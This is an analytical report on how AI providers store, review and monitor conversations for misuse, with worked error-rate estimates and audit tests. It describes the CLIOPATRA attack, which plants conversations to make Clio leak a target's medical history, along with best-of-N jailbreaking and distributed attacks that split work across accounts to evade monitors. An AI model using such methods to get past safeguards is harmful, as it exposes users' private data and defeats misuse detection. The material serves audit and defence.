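Some customers can also hold the encryption key for their stored data in their own cloud account. If a customer disables the key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data it protects after about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. The customer cannot use the key to block some readings of the data and allow others. Disabling the key also doesn't affect content preserved for an investigation, because Anthropic re-encrypts that content outside the customer's key. Anthropic explained in June that the activity feed stays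 readable because the customer's key does not encrypt it.

A customer that holds the key also gets a second log, run by its cloud company. According to an Anthropic help page, this log contains every operation Anthropic performs with the key. But Anthropic keeps keys in memory for short periods, so one logged operation may cover several readings, and its documentation warns against treating the log as a record of each reading. An auditor could still use the log to check a workspace that nobody is using. If the key is in use there but the activity feed is empty, the auditor should ask why, though the cause might be automated scanning.

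Google Cloud gives customers more control over each access to their data. Its Access Approval feature lets them approve or refuse a Google employee's access beforehand, or choose to allow only access that follows from their own support requests. In an emergency, Google may access the data without waiting for approval, and the log marks that access as "auto approved". These entries would be a good place for an auditor to start, after checking that the feature covers the AI service in question.

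### People who read consumer chats

Anthropic says its staff cannot read consumer conversations with Claude by default. The exceptions are when a user agrees to share a conversation as part of giving feedback, and when staff need to review one to enforce the usage policy. Google and OpenAI also have people read consumer chats to improve their models, so a person may read a chat that no classifier has flagged.

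Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Reviewers, some from outside firms, judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to the outside firms. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

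A user can turn off the Keep Activity setting to stop Google from using future chats in this way. People may still read those chats to protect Google, its users or the public. If the user sends feedback with the setting off, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats, and its reviewers may read them.

OpenAI's programme for reviewing ChatGPT conversations became public through a leak. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used internal documents and real prompts to report that people were reading users' prompts to improve the company's models, and that some chats included sensitive personal information. Hundreds of contractors are reportedly among the readers (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The contractors see anonymised conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your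 ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), but OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible. Removing the account name from a chat does not remove personal details in the text itself, such as those in a pasted medical letter.

The contractors' reading of the chats may count as data leakage, depending on whether they were entitled to see them. That depends partly on what OpenAI had told its users. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company that collects the data is responsible for telling users.

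An access review of such a programme needs different criteria, because there is no flag or customer request to match each reading against. For each sampled chat, the auditor can check that the user's settings allowed it to be read that day, that the provider had removed the account details first, and that the contractor was still assigned to the work. To test the anonymising, someone has to read a sample of cleaned chats and count those that still identify a person, which exposes the chats to one more reader.

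Outsiders have very little information about who reads stored conversations or how often. Anthropic's help page does not say how many people are in its "small set" of reviewers, and Google says only that its reviewers read "a subset" of chats. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that 1.45 million accounts were banned between July and December 2025, but that figure does not show how many conversations employees opened. To judge the controls, an outsider would need to know at least how many times conversations were read in a given period and how many of those times the provider could find no good reason for it.

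## Finding misuse in live traffic

Software raises most of the flags that allow a reviewer to open a conversation, since no staff could read millions of conversations a day. It checks individual messages and account signals, and compares activity across sessions and accounts. People then investigate the most worrying cases, and the provider may warn or ban the user or refer the case to the authorities.

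### Checking one message at a time

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage check for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier flags messages on these subjects. A slower model trained to reason about safety then determines what kind of threat, if any, the answer poses, and blocks high-risk answers. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's internal activity as it generates an answer. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check finishes.

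Deciding what to block is much of the difficulty. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences), and to allow benign uses, such as debugging. It expects to allow many low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, but blocks a large fraction of them as a "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer attacks through but blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model has greater cyber capabilities.

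Each classifier is designed to detect only certain kinds of misuse. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware, so an auditor can't use their scores to judge how well such scams are detected. Known images of child sexual abuse are easier to find, because software can match them without judging what they show. OpenAI compares uploads with hashes of images that its own staff or the child-safety organisation Thorn have already identified, and uses a Thorn classifier to look for new ones.

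### Signals from the account

Suppose a thief steals the insurer's API key and uses it to translate restaurant menus. Every prompt is harmless, so a classifier that reads only the text will find nothing. But the requests come from a new country, at ten times the usual volume, and none contains the insurer's system prompt. Payment details can also point to misuse, for example when forty new accounts use one card. Anthropic may ban an account solely because someone created it from an unsupported location.

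Most of these signals are weak evidence on their own. Employees travel, and a company may well pay for forty accounts with one card. The provider may also be unable to tell users apart. OpenAI sees all the insurer's policyholders as one account unless the insurer labels each policyholder's requests with a separate "safety identifier". These identifiers let OpenAI act against one fraudulent policyholder without cutting off the rest.

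### Misuse that no single request reveals

A question about how a login system works reads the same whether it comes from the system's engineer or from someone planning to break in. A user can also combine individually permissible steps into something harmful across several sessions, accounts or products, so OpenAI assesses cyber risk across the whole campaign. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), about a tool that groups conversations by theme, describes a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Their coordinated activity broke the rules, although no single conversation did.

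Detecting this kind of misuse in time to intervene requires comparing many conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) tests a monitor that does this. An ordinary classifier first scores each request for suspiciousness. The monitor then converts the request into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar numbers, and adds it to the nearest group of earlier requests. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This review happens rarely, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

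The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each spread over several accounts, in harmless traffic and compared this monitor with one that reads each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
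| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helps, but it works much better with 10 harmless conversations per harmful one than with 100, and the ratio in real traffic may be 100,000 to one. Brown and colleagues also calculated catch rates leniently, counting an attack as caught once the monitor had refused any one of its harmful requests. Testers who attacked the monitor for two months under 1,159 user IDs found that ambiguous examples could stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and ranking the examples by suspiciousness.

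### Investigation, warning, ban or referral

When an account reaches a set level of biological, chemical or cyber risk, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. An investigator can look into questions a classifier cannot easily judge, such as whether a security firm had permission to test the system it was attacking. Users can also prompt an investigation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports alongside the company's own detection.

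A ban is OpenAI's most severe response. The company may instead watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for a programme for vetted professionals, or withdraw access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because some of the flagged work is legitimate defensive work. For child sexual abuse material, OpenAI bans the account immediately and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes reports to law enforcement.

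An auditor can trace a sample of bans back to the original evidence to check whether the provider had grounds for them. The auditor can also trace a sample of serious flags forward to see whether anyone dealt with them, because a provider could have good grounds for its bans and still leave thousands of flags unread.

### Ten thousand false flags a day

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier flags 95% of the malicious conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so under 1% of the flags are correct. If one reviewer can check 100 flags a day, the provider needs about 100 reviewers, and each will see roughly one malicious conversation a day.

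A second stage can make this manageable. Suppose a slower model rereads every flagged conversation and passes on 90% of the real cases but only 1% of the false flags. The reviewers then receive about 86 real cases and 100 false ones a day, which two of them can handle, but the provider misses about 14 malicious conversations a day, up from five.

| What reaches the reviewers | Real cases | False flags | Share that are real |
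|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag from the classifier | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second stage that passes 1% of false flags | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| After a second stage that passes 10% of false flags | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |

The last row shows why an auditor should ask how the provider measured the second stage. A model that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations may wrongly flag a far larger share of the harmless conversations it receives from the classifier, because these already resemble misuse. Both stages could easily flag a nurse's questions about poisons, for example. The provider therefore has to measure the second stage's error rate on conversations the classifier has flagged.

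False flags also fall mostly on certain users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers ran into the safeguards, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Exam questions pose very little risk, but many of these were on subjects that the classifiers guard.

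Repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because some users' harmless conversations are more likely to be flagged than others'. If every harmless conversation had the same 0.1% chance of a flag, a user with 20 of them would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting two or more flags. For a toxicology student whose harmless conversations each have a 10% chance of a flag, that chance would be about 61%. A rule that suspends anyone with two flags would suspend such a student more often than not.

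Because a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) evaluates monitors by the share of attacks they catch at a chosen false positive rate.

### Estimating what the detectors miss

A provider can count false flags by having people read the flagged conversations, but it has to estimate misses, which in this example are five among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations.

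The most direct method is to label a random sample, but only one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, so a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing any. If reviewers find none, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3,000 malicious conversations a day, thirty times the true number. A sample of a million would contain about ten malicious conversations, but reviewers who mislabel just one harmless conversation in a thousand would add about 1,000 false positives. A sample that large would also expose many innocent users' conversations to staff.

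The provider can find more missed misuse with the same review effort by sampling where misses are most likely. Suppose 50,000 conversations scored just below the classifier's threshold, and reviewers find three malicious ones in a random sample of 5,000. The estimate for all 50,000 is then 30 malicious conversations, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 88. This estimate doesn't cover malicious conversations that the classifier scored as perfectly safe.

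Another method is to plant test accounts. A team that doesn't run the detectors opens 50 accounts, acts out misuse on them under controlled conditions, and counts how many the provider catches. If it catches 40, the true positive rate for this kind of misuse is about 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. If the provider also confirmed 200 real cases in that period, it can estimate that there were 200 / 0.8 = 250 in total and that it missed 50. The exercise also tests everything after the classifier, including whether an investigator opened the case and how long the ban took. However, the testers can act out only the misuse they have thought of. If real offenders are more careful than the testers, the provider will miss more of them than the estimate suggests.

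The remaining method compares two detectors, as ecologists estimate a fish population by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose a text classifier finds 200 misusing accounts in a month, a detector based on account signals finds 150, and 60 accounts are on both lists. The text classifier found 60 of the other detector's 150, or 40%. If it also finds 40% of all misusing accounts, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. The two lists together contain 290 different accounts, so both detectors missed an estimated 210.

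The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an account neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In practice, both detectors tend to catch careless offenders and miss careful ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If another 500 accounts misuse the model in a way that neither detector can pick up, the lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 500 when the true number is 1,000.

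The estimate can also be too high. If one detector specialises in spam and the other in malware, few accounts will be on both lists, which raises the estimate. False flags can raise it too. Suppose 50 of the 200 accounts on one list and 30 of the 150 on the other turn out to be innocent, and none of them are among the 60 on both lists. The corrected estimate is 150 × 120 / 60 = 300. The provider should therefore check both lists for false flags before doing the calculation.

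Anthropic compared Clio's judgements with those of its existing classifiers across groups of conversations. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, Anthropic found misuse that the classifiers had missed and harmless conversations that they had wrongly flagged, including job seekers' CVs and fights in Dungeons & Dragons. Such disagreements help in repairing a classifier, but the correlation doesn't show how many cases both systems missed.

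### Published error rates

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the share of high-risk test cases that its misuse monitor caught.

| Test cases | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The table doesn't include a false positive rate, so a reader can't tell how many of the monitor's flags are real. The catch rates may also differ from those in live traffic. OpenAI built the test from synthetic examples, borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations, and cases that its investigators wanted the system to catch. Borderline cases are harder than average, so the monitor may do better on ordinary misuse. But the test can include only the kinds of misuse that OpenAI already knows about or has imagined.

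OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports the results of an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. These figures count both the model's own refusals and blocks by the safeguards, so they are not the monitor's error rates.

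Anthropic's figures mostly measure change. In August 2026, it reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which a less capable model answers the request, by about 85% in its tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Neither percentage shows how many requests were wrongly blocked before or after the change, or how the change affected the amount of misuse missed. In the worked example, an 85% cut would reduce 10,095 flags to about 1,500, which could include all 95 real cases or none. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no rate.

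As of September 2026, Anthropic said its classifiers' false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and the development of frontier language models. It charges users when these classifiers block a request before Claude has written anything, but not when its other classifiers do. Its explanation of the charges doesn't give the false positive rates, which matter to users who pay for wrongly blocked requests.

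### Published bans and reports

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. According to Anthropic, the number fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, then rose to 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

The eightfold jump in 2026 could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users, or a few people opening accounts in bulk. Anthropic doesn't break down the total by reason, and its stated grounds for enforcement have changed. In August 2025 it mentioned only violations of the usage policy, but by January 2026 it had added violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The total may therefore include many people whose only violation was using the service from an unsupported region, and the earlier counts may not be comparable with the later ones.

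Appeals provide some evidence about wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024, but only 0.4% of all bans. Many wrongly banned users probably never appeal, so the true number of mistakes is likely above 42,000. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, since innocent users have more reason to appeal than spammers do.

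Both companies publish the number of child sexual abuse reports they send to NCMEC. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matching known images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned other offences such as grooming. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

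The totals depend on how many people use each service, what they can upload and how hard the company looks for abuse, so the difference between the companies doesn't show that abuse is more common on OpenAI's products. OpenAI also says that it may send several reports about one user or one image, and that its count includes supplements to earlier reports, so the number of reports doesn't equal the number of offenders.

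Neither company reports on its transparency page how many conversations its classifiers flagged, how many of these a person reviewed, or how many the reviewers confirmed as misuse. The closest figure on either page to a count of reviews is the number of appeals, which covers only users Anthropic had already banned.

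## Monitoring when provider staff may not read the conversations

Misuse detection works best when the provider can store conversations and let a few employees read them, but many business customers allow neither. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers in regulated industries often work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. These customers also have to update contracts and notify their own clients if one more company stores such data.

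Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's software can check each request only as it passes. That can stop someone who asks outright for ransomware, but it is much weaker against misuse spread across conversations. In an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*), a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

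Repeated attempts are also hard to detect if a monitor keeps no record of earlier requests, because it treats each attempt as unrelated to the others. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 has a 92% chance of at least one success.

A provider can keep some information about conversations without keeping their full text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with ZDR, and 500 flags from one account in an hour would stand out. But the user in Houze's example might never trigger a flag. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that a system cannot detect behaviour across time unless it retains something across time. Providers and customers therefore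 have to agree on what the system retains, where it is stored and who can open it.

### Reading summaries instead of conversations

Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by theme, lets staff read descriptions of whole groups. Suppose Maria, a nurse in Leeds, asks for help with a letter about her diabetes. A language model first extracts the features analysts want, such as the topic and language, and writes a short summary without identifying details, such as "the user wants help with a letter about a health condition". An embedding model then turns the summary into a list of numbers, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does with requests, and a clustering algorithm groups it with similar summaries.

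Next, a language model reads a sample of the summaries in each group, and some from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and description for the group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then checks the descriptions and removes any that might still identify someone. Analysts see the remaining groups in a hierarchy, so they can move from a broad group such as "health" to a narrower one such as "letters to doctors".

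Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio gets the overall distribution right, though synthetic conversations probably have clearer topics than real ones. The test provides little evidence about rare misuse, because the accuracy figure would barely change if Clio missed a campaign of 12 conversations among a million.

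In enforcement, Clio is most useful for finding misuse that nobody has built a classifier for, such as the network of search-engine spammers mentioned earlier. Anthropic also used it for extra monitoring around the 2024 US elections. A group description can reveal a new kind of spam, but to ban the spammers, an employee has to trace the group back to its accounts, which removes the privacy that aggregation gave everyone in the group. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it excluded some accounts from the analysis, including organisations with ZDR agreements, so summaries did not solve the problem for the customers who object most to storage.

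### Recovering private facts from the summaries

Clio's protections are heuristics that usually work, but nobody has proved a limit on what can get through. CLIOPATRA, an attack published in March 2026, tested them together. The attacker adds conversations to the data that are written so that Clio is likely to group them with the target's conversation and reveal the target's details in its description of the group. The minimum group size then offers little protection, because it depends on the other conversations in the group coming from unrelated people.

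The researchers tested the attack on synthetic medical conversations. An attacker who knew a target's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the target's medical history in 39% of cases by reading Clio's output. The rate came close to 100% when the pipeline used other language models and the attacker knew more about the target. The final check by a language model failed to catch major leaks.

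Some of that success could be guesswork, because anyone who knows a person's age, sex and main symptom will sometimes name the right illness without seeing any summaries. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the summaries raise the success rate above that of guessing. The attacker also has to see the output, which is easier for an employee with access to Clio than for an outsider who sees only the groups that Anthropic chooses to publish. Even so, the result seriously undermines any claim that the summaries are safe for anyone to read.

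*Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues, replaces the heuristics with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a system releases. Urania clusters the conversations with a differentially private algorithm, collects keywords from each cluster, adds random noise to their counts and keeps the keywords that are still common. The language model writes its description from these keywords alone. Since the limit holds whatever else is in the data, an attacker cannot remove it by adding conversations. In a simple attack the researchers tried, Urania leaked less information than a pipeline modelled on Clio.

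The protection makes the summaries less useful in two ways. First, keywords don't show how the words are connected. "Password", "reset" and "employee" could describe a company's help desk or a phishing campaign against it. Second, small groups of conversations disappear. Suppose a system adds Laplace noise, a common choice in differential privacy, to each topic's count and publishes only topics whose noisy count is above 15. With a scale of one, which keeps the noise within three of zero 95% of the time, a topic with 500 conversations will practically always appear, while a topic with six will appear about once in 16,000 attempts.

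The noise is there to protect Maria, but it would hide the six conversations just as well if they belonged to a fraud ring. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record regardless of content, so it cannot hide a lone patient while exposing a lone offender. It suits questions such as "What do people use this model for?", but a provider that wants to stop a particular attacker needs another method.

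### What "zero" leaves in storage

Providers have instead turned to software that reads individual conversations without showing them to their employees. The 2026 changes are easier to understand if you know what the existing arrangements store.

OpenAI offers two arrangements to customers it approves. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and outputs out of the abuse-monitoring log but leaves every feature available, including those that store conversations or files as application state. Zero Data Retention keeps the same content out of the log and also prevents responses from being stored, even if a program is set to store them. Customers with either arrangement are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

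ZDR does not prevent all storage. OpenAI's Files endpoint is not eligible for it, so a claim file the insurer uploads there stays until someone deletes it. Eligible endpoints can still use the 24-hour encrypted cache. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block features that fall outside ZDR, although its separate arrangement for US health data does block most ineligible features. So even with ZDR on, an auditor has to check which features the insurer's code uses.

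After giving written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a customer for particular models and apply one of two other arrangements. Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag and let its staff read it. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

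| OpenAI arrangement | Prompts and outputs kept for abuse monitoring | Who at OpenAI may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Default | All, for up to 30 days | Staff, under OpenAI's access rules |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, apart from rare image and file cases | Nobody, with the same exception |
| Zero Data Retention | None, apart from rare image and file cases | Nobody, with the same exception |
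| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Selected records, in the customer's own storage | Automated systems only, with the same exception |
| Private Retention | Encrypted records at OpenAI | Automated systems; staff only for the same exception or if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Flagged content | Staff |

In rare cases, OpenAI keeps an image for human review even under Zero Data Retention (ZDR) or Private Retention. It does this when its classifier flags the image as possible child sexual abuse material. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

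Suppose the insurer has told policyholders since January that "our AI provider keeps none of your messages", and in October OpenAI moves the insurer to Safety Retention for one model. The statement becomes false for flagged messages to that model, although nobody at the insurer has changed a setting. An auditor should ask for every notice of such a change, with its date and the models it covers, and compare it with what the insurer was telling policyholders at the time.

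### The 30-day rule and its replacement

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required a copy of traffic to its most capable models to be kept for 30 days. This mattered most to organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already kept other customers' conversations. These organisations could turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the rest. Anthropic stores the copy for customers who buy from it directly, while for customers of Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the cloud company keeps it.

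In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not do the same. But it called the rule "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks spread over many requests.

On 19 August, ten weeks after the rule took effect, a competitor, OpenAI, responded with a preview of Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems compare related interactions, and OpenAI's employees do not see the text. The technical details were not public at that point, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to one.

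Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. Anthropic therefore went without stored content from those customers for a time, although it had called such content essential in August. An auditor checking whether Anthropic monitored its strongest models throughout the autumn would need to know which organisations received this exemption and when each exemption ended.

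### How Private Safety Processing works

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective that draws on OpenAI's setup guide, dates the start of the rollout to 22 September and describes how the system works. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checking, or a sampling policy selects one. OpenAI's system then encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where the record expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry with the record's location so that its automated systems can find it.

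If the systems find a pattern that suggests misuse, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it with its own records. It can also send OpenAI some of the content, for example to appeal.

Because the system stores only referred and sampled interactions, its ability to detect misuse spread across requests depends heavily on how it samples. Suppose an attacker splits a job into 20 requests, none suspicious enough for the classifier to refer, and the system must store at least two of them to detect the connection. If it samples 5% of requests at random, it has a 26% chance of storing two or more. At 20%, the chance is 93%. A policy that samples whole accounts would instead store either all of an account's requests or none. An auditor assessing the claim that OpenAI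 detects misuse across interactions needs the sampling policy as well as the classifier's error rates.

Customers can add their own encryption key, and Convective reports that OpenAI's key alone then cannot decrypt the record. This lets the customer cut off later access to the stored copy. OpenAI's software still handles readable text, because the model has to read the prompt to answer it and the monitoring system has to decrypt the stored record to compare it with others.

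In August, OpenAI was also developing a version for content stored on its own infrastructure and encrypted with the customer's key. In its documentation for Private Retention, OpenAI promises encryption but does not specify who holds the key. A customer should get the answer in writing, because if OpenAI holds the key, its promise that employees cannot read the records depends on its internal access controls.

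### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

In EFS, conversations stay in the customer's storage, and Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic does not mention sampling in its announcement. If the window contains all the traffic, all 20 harmless-looking requests would be available for comparison, as long as the attacker sent them within that period.

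EFS entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system creates a "Safety Case" when it detects a potential threat. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case from its own storage or through an API, and can load it into the software it uses for other security alerts. The Safety Case doesn't contain prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations itself. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot review the conversations, and Anthropic does not use them to train models or classifiers.

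On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within its environment. An auditor of a bank that uses Bedrock would therefore have to ask Amazon as well as Anthropic about the monitoring.

With EFS, a customer can separately choose to store the data in its own systems, use its own encryption keys, and have fully automated review. A company could put the logs in its own cloud account and still allow Anthropic's reviewers to read flagged conversations. The claim "We use EFS" is therefore too vague to audit until the company specifies which of the three options it has turned on.

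Customers on the ZDR version of EFS cannot submit new batches of requests or use Anthropic's hosted agents. This makes the ZDR boundary easier to check than under older ZDR arrangements, where these features still run and store data. Other features that are ineligible for ZDR, such as file uploads, still follow their own retention rules.

Anthropic's documentation gives a general rule that the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years "even with ZDR", but does not state whether this applies to EFS. Pogorelec, citing Anthropic, reports that neither the company nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. Both can be true if Anthropic copies flagged conversations before the transfer, or if the general rule applies only to the older form of ZDR. The customer's contract should settle which is the case.

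| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS, fully configured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Anthropic, or the cloud company that sells the model | Customer's storage | Customer's storage |
| Who holds the keys | The company storing the data, unless the customer adds its own | Customer's key needed if it adds one | Customer |
| What the provider's staff can see | Conversations opened through a controlled route, for example after a flag | Alert category and severity | No conversation content |
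| Who investigates first | Anthropic | Customer, though OpenAI can act on the alert | Customer |
| Remaining exceptions | Flagged content and legal duties | Images flagged as possible child abuse | Legal duties, and possibly the two-year rule for flagged content |

None of this applies to ordinary consumer accounts. Axios reported that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not cover its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic already kept consumer conversations before June.

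### What a customer can check for itself

A customer cannot search a provider's servers for a copy that should not exist, but it can run tests that would expose some failures. Storing the records in its own account also gives the customer better evidence.

| Claim | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR is on for this OpenAI project | Ask the API to store a response, then try to retrieve it | Whether another log kept a copy |
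| This Claude workspace does not have 30-day retention | Send a request to Claude Fable 5 and see whether the API refuses it | Whether Anthropic deletes what the setting covers |
| Only automated systems read the stored records | Look for unexpected reads in the storage account's own access log | Whether a person saw text that the software had read |
| No Anthropic employee views the content | Look for entries in Anthropic's record of staff access | Whether every internal tool creates an entry |
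| The system catches misuse spread over several sessions | Act out such a campaign, with the provider's consent, and wait for an alert | Campaigns unlike the one in the test |

The second test works because Anthropic rejects requests to that model from workspaces whose retention settings do not meet its requirements. A refusal is therefore good evidence about the setting, but a successful request could come from a workspace that is on EFS, under ordinary retention, or covered by a special exemption.

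The storage log in the third test is useful because the cloud company writes it, so an engineer at the model's provider cannot easily alter it. If the monitoring system normally reads records within a minute of their arrival, a burst of reads at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar account needs an explanation. But the log shows which account fetched a record, not where the text went afterward. A program could fetch a conversation for safety checks and also display it on an employee's screen, and the log would look the same as if the program had only run the checks.

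The record of staff access is now easier for some customers to get. According to Anthropic, it turns on automatically when customers who get customer-managed keys through EFS on Anthropic's own platform attach their first key. If one of these customers has also turned off human review, any entry showing that an employee viewed the customer's content would need an immediate explanation.

Running the last test without the provider's agreement is a bad idea because the account could lose access and the customer's own security team might spend a day investigating. If the provider agrees, an auditor could plan 20 campaigns of different lengths, some within one account and some across several. If the system catches 12, the estimated catch rate for campaigns like these is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. This estimate is imprecise, but far more informative than a statement that the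 system is "designed to" find patterns.

Gogia thought that OpenAI's scheme was feasible to build, because security teams have long worked from derived signals, and that verifying it would be the hard part. The table supports his view on verification. A customer can test settings and look at outputs, but only the provider can inspect the program between them, which reads everything.

### What hardware attestation would add

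Remote attestation is a way to check which program is running on someone else's computer. The program runs in a protected part of a processor, whose memory the machine's administrators cannot read. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of its code and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version the customer has approved. It releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the hashes match.

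Suppose an engineer at the provider changes the monitoring program so that it copies conversations to a staff dashboard. The altered program has a different hash, so the customer's key service won't give it the key, and the stored records remain unreadable. Without attestation, the key service can verify only that the request came from the provider's account, so it would release the key to the altered program too.

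Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, attestation and protected processing can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that these guarantees can be audited. Tetali also names problems with such designs, including where the boundary of trust lies, how to handle appeals and incidents, and what happens when the software changes.

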